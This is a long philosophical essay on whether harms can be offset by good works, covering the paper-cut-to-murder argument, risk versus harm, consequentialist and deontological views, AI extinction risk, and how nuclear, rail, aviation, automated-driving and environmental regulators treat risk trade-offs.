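Anyone who thinks donations can offset small wrongs but not murder has to say which wrongs are too serious to offset. John, Askell and Wilkinson (2024), in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, argue that there is no good place to draw the line. They consider offsets that spare other people a similar harm but do nothing for the victims. In their example, Marvin enjoys arson and burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then pays for fire safety in poor countries, which prevents at least as many deaths. They set out five principles that each look plausible but can't all be true.

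- **Minimal Offsetting:** An offset of this type makes at least one otherwise wrong act permissible.
- **No Extreme Offsets:** For at least some wrong acts, no possible offset is enough.
- **Non-Arbitrariness:** If some offset is enough for one wrong, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, is enough for any wrong that is only negligibly worse.
- **Transitivity:** If one wrong is at least as serious as a second, and the second is at least as serious as a third, then the first is at least as serious as the third.
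- **Deontic Density:** Between any two wrongs that differ noticeably in seriousness, there is a possible wrong in between.

We can use risks to build a finite chain of tiny steps from a trivial wrong to murder, which density alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose that an act has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing a stranger, and that some donation offsets it. An act with a 2 in 1,000,000 chance is barely worse, so some donation must offset that as well. Continuing in this way, we reach an act that is certain to kill the stranger, and some donation must offset that too. The chain stops only if some donation can offset one act but no donation of any size can offset the next. John and colleagues use a similar chain, which starts with a paper cut and continues through acts that are increasingly likely to be murder.

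Anyone who thinks even one offset of this type works therefore seems to face a choice between letting people offset any wrong, including Marvin's arson, and accepting a sharp break. John and colleagues find both options unacceptable, so they reject Minimal Offsetting and conclude that no such offset works. They include ordinary carbon offsets because, like Stefánsson, they think a flight and its offset affect different people. A traveller may still be obliged to pay after flying, but the payment doesn't make the flight permissible.

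One could soften the first option by saying that murder can be offset in principle, but only by an offset larger than anyone could provide. John and colleagues rule this out by counting any offset that is possible at all. One could also defend a sharp break by saying that some kinds of wrong are far worse than others, as Alexander does about breaking moral rules. But the chain of risks still connects the lesser wrongs to the worse ones, because an act can have any probability of being the worse kind.

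### A gradual limit

The second option is easier to accept than it looks, because an offset can be partial. Foerster defines a partial offset as one that leaves an act wrong, but less wrong than it would have been. Suppose that a paper cut is a wrong of size 1, a broken arm is 100 and a murder is 10,000, and that helping other people can reduce a wrong by at most 5. A donation can then fully offset a wrong of 5, but it leaves 0.1 of a wrong of 5.1, and 9,995 of a murder. The cut-off at 5 is inconsistent with Non-Arbitrariness, but an act just beyond it is only very slightly wrong after the donation.

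John and colleagues accept a cut-off like this themselves. They allow that killing someone might be permissible if it were necessary to save a certain number of people, but not if it would save one fewer. They don't think the cut-off is arbitrary, because the killing becomes more seriously wrong only gradually as the number saved falls below it. Defenders of partial offsets can defend their own cut-off in the same way.

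The gradual view has more trouble explaining why helping one person should reduce a wrong done to another. John and colleagues think it is wrong to punch a coworker in the face even if you then give a large sum to an anti-bullying charity, and the donation doesn't seem to make the punch any less wrong. Elson says the same about pulling his cat's tail. In *Moral Indulgences*, Chan and Crummett (2019) hold that some offsets are permissible when the good act goes beyond duty and does more good than the bad act did harm. This is stricter than requiring the good to match the harm, but the anti-bullying donation seems to meet it.

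### Treating risks and harms separately

A better reply is that lowering a person's risk differs from making up for harm to her. When Annie takes the bullet out of the gun, she returns Ben's risk to what it was, rather than outweighing a wrong to him by helping somebody else. On this view, an offset can cancel even a large risk if it lowers the same person's risk by as much before any harm happens, but helping other people can't cancel even a small harm. The argument from paper cuts to murder therefore fails at the first step, because a donation that helps others doesn't offset the paper cut either. In a later blog post, Foerster explains carbon offsetting this way, comparing it to repairing a car's faulty brakes before driving, which prevents the harm rather than outweighing it.

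John and colleagues object with the case of Carolina, a mercenary whose employer wants her to kill civilians. She fires several rounds almost straight up, so that they will come down on a crowd about 30 seconds later. Then she feels ashamed and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She has no idea who will pick it up, and she has still done something terrible even if we suppose the vest lowers each person's risk of death by as much as the bullets raised it. John and colleagues argue that any principled view that condemns Carolina must also condemn carbon offsets, because the two cases have the same causal structure.

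Intent can't be the whole difference between Carolina, who means to kill people, and a traveller, who doesn't. Hill's shooter, who dissolved other people's bullets, fired only out of curiosity, and he is still a murderer. Byrne's view explains both cases more convincingly. The vest cancels the extra risk that Carolina imposed, but when her bullet hits someone she has also killed him, and reducing his other risks doesn't change that. John and colleagues would say that a flight kills particular people too, whereas Byrne thinks it only raises their risk. People who accept this reply about murder can therefore still disagree about carbon.

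It also removes the need for a sudden break in the chain of risks. Suppose an act has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing someone, and the agent lowers that person's other risks by the same amount. There is still a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the agent will kill him and wrong him in a way the offset can't cancel. If the act has a 50% chance of killing him, the chance of such a wrong is also 50%. An offset therefore leaves gradually more to justify as the act becomes more dangerous.

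### Doing the good without the harm

Most versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, reject offsets, although consequentialists might seem the most likely to accept them. The comparison below uses Askell's figures for the steak to show why.

| | No steak | Steak |
|---|---|---|
| No donation | 0 | −10 |
| $50 donation | +50 | +40 |

Eating the steak and donating is better than doing neither, but skipping the steak and donating is better still. The steak makes the outcome 10 units worse whether or not we donate, so the donation doesn't cancel that harm. If we must always do what has the best result, we should donate and skip the steak.

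Some consequentialists require only results that are good enough. John and colleagues argue that this doesn't help if "good enough" depends on how good the available options are, because the harm still makes the result worse by the same amount. If "good enough" means a fixed level of value for the whole world, Marvin could burn down the house whenever the world was happy enough. Foerster describes another version, which requires people to do enough good over their whole lives. This version permits offsets, but it would apparently also permit a great philanthropist to commit a murder.

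Some people wouldn't donate unless they ate the steak. Actualists, who judge an act by what the agent would in fact do afterwards, compare eating and donating (+40) with doing neither (0) and conclude that such a person may eat it. Askell finds this view more plausible than its rival, possibilism, on which eating the steak is wrong because the person could skip it and still donate. But unwillingness to donate is a weak excuse when the agent could change her mind. One reader of *Ethics Offsets* commented that a traveller who will pay for an offset only if she may fly is negotiating with herself. Another compared the millionaire to a hostage-taker who holds the malaria victims hostage and demands to be allowed to commit the murder.

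The comparison with hostages also shows that an agent's unwillingness can give others a reason to accept a deal without justifying what the agent does. A parent may have good reason to pay a kidnapper, but the kidnapper can't cite that reason to justify the kidnapping. Similarly, if the operator of the chemical plant refuses to build a flood wall unless it is allowed to keep emitting, the town might sensibly accept the deal because it can't change the operator's mind. But the operator can change its own mind, so its refusal doesn't justify the emissions.

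Sometimes doing the good requires doing the harm. In one of Foerster's cases, someone blocks the path to five people who need rescuing, and a rescuer can get past only by stepping on his foot. Foerster doesn't count this as offsetting, because the rescue requires the harm. John and colleagues mention a business trip that earns the money to offset its own emissions. They also doubt that this is offsetting, and suggest that the traveller is choosing the lesser evil.

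The claim that only a dangerous activity can pay for a benefit is often only partly true. Suppose that a cleaner process would cause no deaths but earn the chemical plant less, so that it could afford only a lower flood wall, which prevents 1.5 expected deaths a year instead of two. The emissions are then needed to prevent only 0.5 expected deaths a year, while they cause one. The operator can't use the other 1.5 prevented deaths to justify the emissions, because the cleaner process would prevent those too.

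### Threshold deontology and the lesser evil

Threshold deontology is the view that constraints apply only until the harm at stake is large enough. Foot's judge may not frame an innocent man to save five hostages, but a threshold deontologist might allow it if the mob were about to kill a million people. The judge would then have a lesser-evil justification, meaning that harming one person was the only way to prevent a much greater harm to others.

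A lesser-evil justification differs from offsetting mainly because the harm has to be necessary. If the judge could save the million by sending in the police, he couldn't frame the man and then justify it by citing the million lives. The benefit must also be far greater than the harm, whereas an offset is supposed to work by matching it. And even when the harm is justified, it isn't cancelled. The framed man has lost his life for other people's sake, and his family could still have a claim to compensation.

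Alexander would permit a murder that cures cancer, and that murder is a lesser evil if the cure depends on it. Suppose instead that a scientist has already found the cure and wants to kill a rival as a reward for publishing it. She would save just as many patients, but she could do so without killing anyone. The millionaire with $334,000 could also donate without killing anyone, so threshold deontology doesn't support his killing, however much he adds to the donation.

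### Risking everyone's lives

An activity can carry a tiny probability of an enormous harm, such as the end of humanity. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a bridge as it opens, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to the head of the AI company OpenAI deciding whether to release GPT-5, which came out shortly after he wrote. If the release had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. Häggström gives this figure great weight but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

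A larger expected loss makes an offset more expensive. By GiveWell's figures, saving 8,000 people from malaria would cost $24 million to $40 million, which a large company could easily afford. But extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10 quadrillion people (10¹⁶) could still live on Earth. Including them raises the expected loss from 8,000 to 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive today, so no malaria charity could save that many. An offset that instead reduced the chance of extinction from another cause by 1 in 1,000,000 would match the added risk whether or not we count future people.

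Extinction is also irreversible, so a developer could not correct a mistake afterwards, as a company can when it finds it has planted too few trees. This rules out any offset that would take effect only after the danger had arisen. It also calls for a wide margin of error because, as Häggström notes, nobody has reliable estimates of the risk from releasing a new AI model. If credible estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a cautious developer would have to remove a risk of 1 in 100, a hundred times the lowest estimate. This uncertainty further increases the offset required, possibly beyond what a developer could achieve.

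After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so a developer could not meet the compensation condition that Kumar set for airlines. Any justification that relies on paying victims later therefore fails in this case. The same objection doesn't apply to an offset that prevents anyone's risk from rising, because such an offset doesn't depend on compensation.

Another difficulty is that AI companies have asked almost nobody for consent, whereas the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström accepts, following Hansson, that giving every person a veto would stop most large projects, so he calls for democratic consent by a well-informed public. An offset can't replace that consent, even if it is exactly the right size. People may have good reasons to refuse to exchange a familiar danger for a new one, and a company that makes the exchange for them denies them that choice.

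The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given 2% as the highest chance of extinction from AI that he would accept, which he calls his Faust parameter. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. This is closer to a lesser-evil justification than to offsetting, because the protection would come from the AI itself. It therefore works only if there is no safer way to get the same protection. If all other threats together posed a 5% risk of extinction, AI that added a 2% risk would have to remove two-fifths of the existing risk to keep the total from rising.

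Häggström warns that developers might apply such a limit separately to each new model, in which case a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than survival. Offsets would soon run out. If other threats posed a 5% risk and each release added 2 percentage points, a developer could offset two releases by removing 4 points of that risk. At most one point would then remain, too little to offset a third release.

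## How do safety rules in nuclear power, rail, aviation and automated driving treat offsets?

Regulators of several dangerous industries let an operator make up for a weakness in one part of a system by strengthening another. A traveller can decide on her own to buy a carbon offset, but the rules limit which trades an operator may make and usually require someone outside the company to agree. Regulators give no credit for unrelated good works, but they don't always require a trade to protect the same people the operator endangers.

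### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor based on detailed commitments about its equipment and procedures. An operator that wants to relax a commitment can support its request with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that traces the ways an accident could start and estimates how often each would end badly. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* explains how its staff judge such requests.

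The limits in this guide apply to two frequencies. Core damage frequency is how often an accident would damage the reactor core, per year of operating one reactor. Large early release frequency covers only accidents in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures could protect people nearby. The table gives both per million reactor-years.

| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
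|---|---|---|
| None | None | It satisfies the risk limits |
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | The NRC considers it without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's totals are below 100 and 10 |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A change has to satisfy both limits. The NRC calls the limits intentionally blurry, so an operator whose change slightly exceeds one may still argue for it, for example by pointing to safety benefits that the model leaves out. Where the NRC lets an operator approve changes itself, the operator must stay within the limits.

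The guide also covers combined requests, in which one change raises risk and another lowers it. Suppose a plant is currently allowed to run for three days while one of its emergency diesel generators is being repaired, and the operator wants to extend this to 14 days. If the electricity grid failed during the repair, the plant would have less backup power for cooling the core, so the operator offers to install an additional generator. The figures here are invented and are again per million reactor-years.

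| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Plant today | 40 | 4 |
| Longer repairs | +12 | +0.8 |
| Additional generator | −13 | −0.9 |
| Plant afterwards | 39 | 3.9 |

On their own, the longer repairs would add more than 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, so the NRC would not normally consider them. Together with the new generator, they leave the plant slightly safer than before, so the request satisfies both limits.

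Now suppose the operator offers to brace its pipes against earthquakes instead, and the model gives this the same value of −13. The total is the same, but the NRC's staff would object. Under the guide, an operator should not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones such as earthquakes, even when both affect the same safety function. A combined request should also not raise the risk from any accident sequence that is already significant, and with the bracing, the risk from a loss of power would still be 12 units higher. Even a generator worth −11.5 might break this second rule, although the net increase of 0.5 falls in the lowest band.

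The guide doesn't explain why such exchanges are unacceptable when the total risk is unchanged. One likely reason is that the two risk estimates aren't equally reliable. Plants have much experience with power failures but very little with severe earthquakes, and the NRC warns that models of different hazards can err in different directions. An operator that accepts a well-measured increase in one risk in exchange for a poorly measured decrease in another may have made the plant more dangerous without knowing it.

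The NRC says the changes in a combined request should be related, for example by affecting the same system or the same kind of accident, but it doesn't rule out unrelated changes. One part of the initial guess is therefore too strong. Still, both frequencies count only accidents at the reactor, so any lives an operator saved by paying for highway crash barriers would not count.

A plant that meets the numerical limits must also keep adequate safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection, so that the public stays safe if one of them fails. These layers guard against failures that nobody has thought to include in the model. The NRC says, for instance, that analysts can't yet calculate how a badly run organisation affects safety. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't rely too heavily on staff following procedures to make up for weaker equipment.

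After the NRC approves the longer repairs, it also continues to treat them and the generator as a combination. If the operator wants to change one part, it has to show whether the rest is still acceptable. A rule like this would stop the chemical plant's operator from neglecting its flood wall.

### How the NRC counts small changes and overdue repairs

Dividing a risky programme into small steps can defeat a limit on each step, as the example of the two skiers showed. The NRC therefore tracks the cumulative effect of changes. For example, plants may replace the prescriptive fire rules with NFPA 805, a standard that lets them use risk assessments. According to the NRC's *Self-Approval Thresholds for NFPA 805* (2019), the total increase in risk may not exceed twice the RG 1.174 guideline, with one share for the switch to NFPA 805 and one for all later changes. An operator may approve a later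 change itself if it adds less than 0.1 per million reactor-years to the core damage frequency and less than 0.01 to the frequency of large early releases. These changes still count towards the total, and ten of just under 0.1 add up to nearly 1.

The fire rules also specify which baseline to use. Under the NRC's *NFPA 805 Final Regulatory Guide Issues*, an older staff paper, the operator compares its plant after the switch with a plant that fully complies with the fire rules, rather than with its own plant as it is. If a required fire wall is missing, the operator gets no credit for building it, because the compliant plant already has one. But if the NRC had granted an exemption from the wall and the operator gave it up, the operator could count the improvement. Barry and Cullity's Moralized Baseline treats existing duties in much the same way.

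The NRC also checks whether the protection offered as an offset would work. When the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland asked to switch to NFPA 805, some of its plans relied on workers going to other parts of the plant during a fire, for instance to operate equipment by hand. The standard requires the plant's operator to evaluate the additional risk of relying on such actions. The NRC looked at whether the workers would have lighting, radios, tools and enough time, and whether the smallest shift would have enough people. It accepted the plans on condition that the operator finish revising its procedures and training.

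The NRC does not seem to have replaced Revision 3 of RG 1.174, which dates from 2018, but it is working on related guidance and rules. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) issued a separate guide for evaluating changes at plants that use a newer, technology-neutral approach to licensing. That August it asked for comments on new overall measures of risk for commercial plants, in its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), and held a public meeting on a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

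### Rail

Under the French railway principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The principle became part of the European railway standard EN 50126, whose second part covers risk acceptance criteria (SIST, 2018). The first part applies to changes in existing railways as far as is reasonably practicable, but not to the unchanged parts (*EN 50126-1:2017/A1:2024*, 2024). According to Global Railway Review, the European Union also accepts comparison with a reference system as one of three ways to judge significant changes to a railway, along with following codes of practice and estimating the risk explicitly.

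Whether the rule allows offsets depends on the word "globally", which the French regulator for guided transport, STRMTG, explains in its guide for metros, trams and similar systems. The guide, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), uses the newer name GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "as good". Under this guide, a gain in another part of the structure can make up for a structural weakness, as can an operating or maintenance measure that makes the weakness acceptable. For example, a tram with a longer braking distance might have better obstacle detection or run more slowly through crossings.

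STRMTG rules out two kinds of trade. First, an operator may not make up for weaker protection against accidents that strike many people at once, such as derailments and fires, with better protection against accidents that strike individuals, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. Suppose a new metro's signalling would cause an average of 0.2 more deaths a year through collisions, while its platform doors would prevent an average of one death a year from falls onto the track. The metro would save 0.8 lives a year on balance, but STRMTG would not accept the doors as a reason for the worse signalling.

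STRMTG gives two reasons for the rule: the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them, which press coverage can heighten. Neither explains why a passenger who dies alone should count for less than one who dies with fifty others. A better defence might be that engineers can count falls from platforms every year but must estimate the risk of a rare disaster largely from models.

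The other excluded trade is closer to offsetting. A new tram line draws people out of their cars. Suppose a line would kill one more person a year than a comparable existing line, but would prevent three road deaths. Building the tram would directly prevent those deaths, and many of the people saved would be its own passengers. STRMTG nevertheless forbids the operator to count them, because almost any tram could look safe compared with the roads, and counting prevented road deaths would therefore inevitably make future systems less safe.

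That argument is about incentives rather than rights, but it reaches the same conclusion as Barry and Cullity's Attributional Baseline, which gives no credit for preventing risks that other people would have created. The French rule may lead to more deaths in a particular case, if the safer tram is too expensive to build and people keep driving. STRMTG evidently thinks designers will usually find a way to build the safer tram if they can't justify a less safe one by pointing to the risks of driving.

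The regulator holds that calculations alone can't establish that a whole system is safe, because too many factors interact. An independent qualified body has to assess how the operator demonstrates safety, and the state approves the safety files for projects that need authorisation. The level of safety that counts as "equivalent" rises as good practice improves, so an operator can't copy a tram from 1990 and claim that it is as safe as what already exists.

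### Aviation

Under section 21.21 of the US aviation regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft design that doesn't meet a particular safety requirement if other factors compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety. No feature of the aircraft may make it unsafe, even if other factors compensate for it. A special rule on fuel tanks in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the same formula and gives the decision to the responsible FAA certification office. For individual pieces of equipment, the FAA's *Approval for deviation* similarly requires the manufacturer to show that "factors or design features" compensate for each standard it wants to depart from.

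Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow a plane after landing, but deploying one in flight can be catastrophic. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The FAA's rules for airliners required manufacturers to show that a plane would remain controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. For some later designs that was very hard to show, so the FAA accepted additional locks and evidence that deployment in flight was extremely improbable, which in aviation means less than about once in a billion flight hours. It treated these as equivalent to being able to survive a deployment.

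Both approaches protect the same passengers from the same accident. The compensation has to serve the purpose of the requirement that the design doesn't meet. A manufacturer couldn't have offered more comfortable emergency exits in place of the locks, even if a calculation had shown that the exits would save as many lives, because the exits would have done nothing about a reverser opening at altitude. This allows a narrower range of offsets than the nuclear guide, which counts all accidents that damage the core in one total.

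The FAA lets commercial space launch companies replace most safety requirements with equally safe alternatives, but not the main limits on public risk. Under the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), an applicant must "clearly and convincingly" show that the alternative is as safe as the requirement it replaces. For an ordinary launch, the limits that can't be replaced this way allow an average of no more than one casualty among the public per 10,000 launches, and a risk to any individual of no more than one in a million. Companies can still choose how to meet these limits.

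### Removing a safety measure in the UK

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, by contrast, requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that "reasonably practicable" means an operator may leave out a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

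The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out its general approach in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). As a rough guide, it treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most a member of the public should face from an industrial activity, and 1 in 1,000 as the most for a worker. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The risk from the chemical plant's emissions, 1 in 100,000, falls between the limit for the public and the broadly acceptable level, so the operator has to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

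Suppose a filter would prevent the one death a year that the emissions cause, and a cost-benefit analysis values this at £2 million. No fixed rule determines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but in evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s, HSE suggested that costs might have to be twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high ones. The operator would then have to fit the filter if it cost less than £4 million a year, or perhaps as much as £20 million if the risk were high. The flood wall doesn't affect this calculation, so an operator that has already prevented two deaths a year still has to take the next reasonable measure.

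Some companies have argued that they should be free to remove a safety measure if it costs far more to maintain than it is worth. *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, which HSE published in 2003, lists this "reverse ALARP" argument as a pitfall. The argument reverses the duty to reduce risk by using cost-benefit analysis to justify lowering an existing standard.

This creates a difference between not adding a protection and removing one. Two factories might both lack sprinklers, one because its owner never installed them and the other because its owner took them out to save on maintenance. The workers face the same risk, but the second owner has more to explain. McMahan's firefighter faced a version of this problem when he moved the net away from someone who was already jumping. Another, simpler explanation is that the second owner had already paid to install the sprinklers, and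 keeping them is usually cheap. That would justify treating the two cases differently even if removing a protection were morally no worse than never providing it.

The NRC is more willing to let operators accept some added risk. RG 1.174 allows small increases in risk if the benefits are proportionate, and these can include lower costs and less unnecessary work. The NRC also expects operators who look for rules that are too strict to look for places where the rules should be stricter.

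### Automated driving

An automated car that lowers the overall risk of death will still sometimes kill people who would have lived if a human had been driving. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Her family's loss would remain even if a later version of the car prevented many more deaths than it caused, though that would be a good result overall.

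In 2017, a German government ethics commission held that the state may license automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. As long as the balance was positive, the risks that engineers couldn't remove were no reason to ban the technology. But the commission forbade offsetting victims against one another when a crash is unavoidable. Under its rules, a car may not select one pedestrian to die to save two others, although general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.

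These two positions look inconsistent, because licensing the cars also exchanges some victims for others. The commission answered that programming which reduces the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including the interest of those who later become victims. This is the ex ante contractualists' argument, and it no longer works once the car can predict who will die.

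Suppose human drivers in a city of one million kill 100 people a year. An automated fleet replaces them all and kills 20 a year. Perhaps five of these 20 would also have died under human drivers. The fleet has saved 95 people and killed 15 who would have lived. Before anyone knows who will die, each resident's yearly risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, if everyone faces the same risk.

This is not obviously acceptable under the doctrine of doing and allowing. The company that runs the fleet does harm to 20 people, whereas if it had stayed out of the city, it would only have allowed human drivers to kill 100. The Attributional Baseline is no more favorable, because all 20 deaths count against the company.

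Unruh's suggestion of considering each particular harm separately gives a more plausible result here, because the fleet causes and prevents the same kind of harm. A pedestrian's risk of being killed by a car goes down, and nobody has to accept a new danger in return for protection from a different one, as the chemical plant's neighbours do with the flood wall. This also explains why the fleet seems easier to accept than Kamm's ambulance, which saves patients by not braking for pedestrians.

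Another way to justify the fleet doesn't rely on the deaths it prevents. If ordinary driving is a fair social practice in Hansson's sense, running a fleet that is at least as safe as a careful driver should be one too. The lives the fleet saves are then a further reason for it, and the company isn't using them to excuse conduct that would otherwise be wrong.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules give an indicative absolute figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

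The standard of a careful driver matters because a few dangerous people raise the average death rate. Suppose careful, sober drivers kill 0.5 people per 100 million miles, but drunk and reckless ones bring the average to 1.2. A fleet that kills 0.8 would have a positive balance of risks compared with drivers as a whole. But if it mainly replaced careful drivers, more people would die. The overall condition is also needed because cheap rides might encourage people to travel more. A fleet that halved the death rate per mile would still increase deaths by 10% if people travelled 2.2 times as far.

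France also applies its GAME principle to automated road transport, where it is stricter in one respect. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), an operator may again balance a weakness in one part of its system with a gain in another, but may not count the safety gained when people switch to its system from conventional road vehicles. The law sets the standard by the existing level of safety or by systems that provide comparable services. If the operator uses a reference system, it should normally choose another automated one with at least two years of good operating experience, and it can't choose one with a poor safety record. By contrast, some AI developers' policies let them weaken their protections if a competitor's are weaker, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The operator must also analyse every route separately, because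 a system that is safe on one street may not be safe on another.

### What the crash data show

For several years the best evidence on automated driving has come from Waymo, which runs robotaxis without human drivers in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, compares the company's crashes up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 85% lower for crashes involving a serious injury or worse, 92% lower for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% lower both for those that injured cyclists and for those that injured motorcyclists.

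The separate figures for each group matter more for this question than the total. A fleet could protect its passengers very well but endanger pedestrians, and still reduce harm overall. The pedestrians could then complain, as people along Greg's river could, that someone else was getting the benefit. The results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists suggest that Waymo's cars were safer for each of these groups as well.

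Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and the comparison involves some judgement, because human drivers don't report all their crashes. The crash count also includes crashes that other drivers caused. If a speeding driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, this counts as a robotaxi crash, although it would be odd to say that Waymo had done the harm. Insurance claims are a closer measure of who caused the harm. In a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

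Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. At the American average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 0.7 deaths on average in 56.7 million miles, with a 49% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The injury data make it likely that the cars also kill fewer people, but this is an inference. Serious injuries and deaths don't always have the same causes, and a software fault could affect every car in a fleet on the same day.

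### Do regulators ever credit unrelated good works?

| Rule | What an operator may trade | Boundary | Who decides | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear, RG 1.174 | One change in equipment or procedure against another | One plant | The NRC, apart from some very small changes | Limits on total and added risk, defence in depth, safety margins |
| French metros and trams, GAME | A weakness against another feature or an operating measure | One transport system | An independent assessor and the state | Binding technical rules, protection from collective accidents |
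| French automated road transport, GAME | The same | One system on its route or area | A qualified assessor as part of official approval | Binding technical rules, a safety analysis of every route |
| US aircraft, section 21.21 | A missed requirement against compensating factors | One design | The FAA | No unsafe feature |
| UK workplaces, ALARP | The cost of a measure against the risk it removes | Each measure | The operator first, then HSE and the courts | Tolerable limits and existing good practice |
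| UK automated vehicles | Deaths caused against deaths prevented | All roads in Great Britain | The government | The standard of a careful, competent driver |

Most of these rules fit the guess that offsets are judged within a single system. The British test for automated vehicles is an exception because it concerns road safety across the whole country, and RG 1.174 allows some offsetting between unrelated changes within one plant.

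The requirement that the same people must benefit is much looser. Core damage frequency doesn't measure anyone's personal risk, so the NRC can approve a change without asking which neighbours gain or lose by it. The French rules set a single overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties. The guide for automated transport does describe these as three groups for whom operators must respect the principle, but the wording of the law doesn't clearly stop an operator from making passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe. Taking individual complaints seriously would require a separate minimum level of safety for each group.

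Operators get no credit under any of these rules for unrelated good works. Most of the rules measure only the risk of the activity itself, so a donation or a highway barrier is not counted, whereas carbon and pollution schemes let a company count reductions made elsewhere. The French guides exclude even a benefit that the new system itself produces. Of the chemical plant's four measures, the new storage tank would be the most likely to count under rules like these, and only if the old tank had met the legal standard.

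Regulators' stated reasons for these rules are mostly practical, such as keeping standards from slipping and allowing for errors in the models. These reasons would be just as good if causing a death were no worse than failing to prevent one, so the rules don't show that regulators accept the doctrine of doing and allowing. The rules for automated cars show that a regulator will let a company run a system that kills people if the system makes everyone safer. But the British government must also aim for automated cars that drive as well as a careful person, however many lives the cars save elsewhere.

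## Why do offsets often deliver less than they promise?

The safety rules for reactors, trams and aircraft give an operator no credit for preventing deaths elsewhere, but environmental law is more permissive. Since the 1970s, companies in the United States have been able to pay for pollution cuts at other people's factories, and developers who fill in wetlands now often pay for new ones elsewhere. These schemes are the longest-running examples of offsetting between separate places and parties. Carbon markets later spread the idea around the world, and researchers have checked many of the results.

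### Air pollution and wetlands

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how dirty the air may be. A large new factory in a region that already exceeds the limits would add to the pollution, but banning new factories there would be very costly. As a compromise, the EPA decided in 1976 to let companies build large new sources of pollution in these regions if they obtained cuts from other sources, usually in the same region. Congress wrote a version of this rule into the Act a year later.

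For the pollutants that form ozone, the offsetting cuts must exceed the new emissions. The required ratio ranges from 1.1 to 1 in mildly polluted regions to 1.5 to 1 in the worst. A refinery unit that would emit 100 tons a year in Los Angeles, which is in the worst class, needs cuts of 150 tons. The extra 50 tons provide a margin for error and also help bring the region within its limit.

The Act also requires the cuts to be legally binding before the company gets its permit and to take effect before the new source starts up. Cuts that the law already requires don't count, and Barry and Cullity's Moralized Baseline would exclude them too. Even with an offset, the company must fit very strict controls to the new source, consider other sites and processes, and show that the project's benefits significantly outweigh its costs.

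Some of the cuts sold as offsets would have happened anyway. A factory that goes out of business can often sell credits for the pollution it no longer emits. The air is then dirtier than it would have been if the factory had closed and nobody had bought its credits, even though regulators can answer that their plan for the region had already allowed for those emissions.

Companies can avoid most of these conditions by making the trade inside a single plant. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an EPA rule that let states treat a whole plant as one source of pollution. A plant could then add a dirty boiler without a permit for a new source if it closed an equally dirty one. In 2024 the Court abandoned the case's famous principle of deference to agencies, but it left the ruling on the EPA rule in place.

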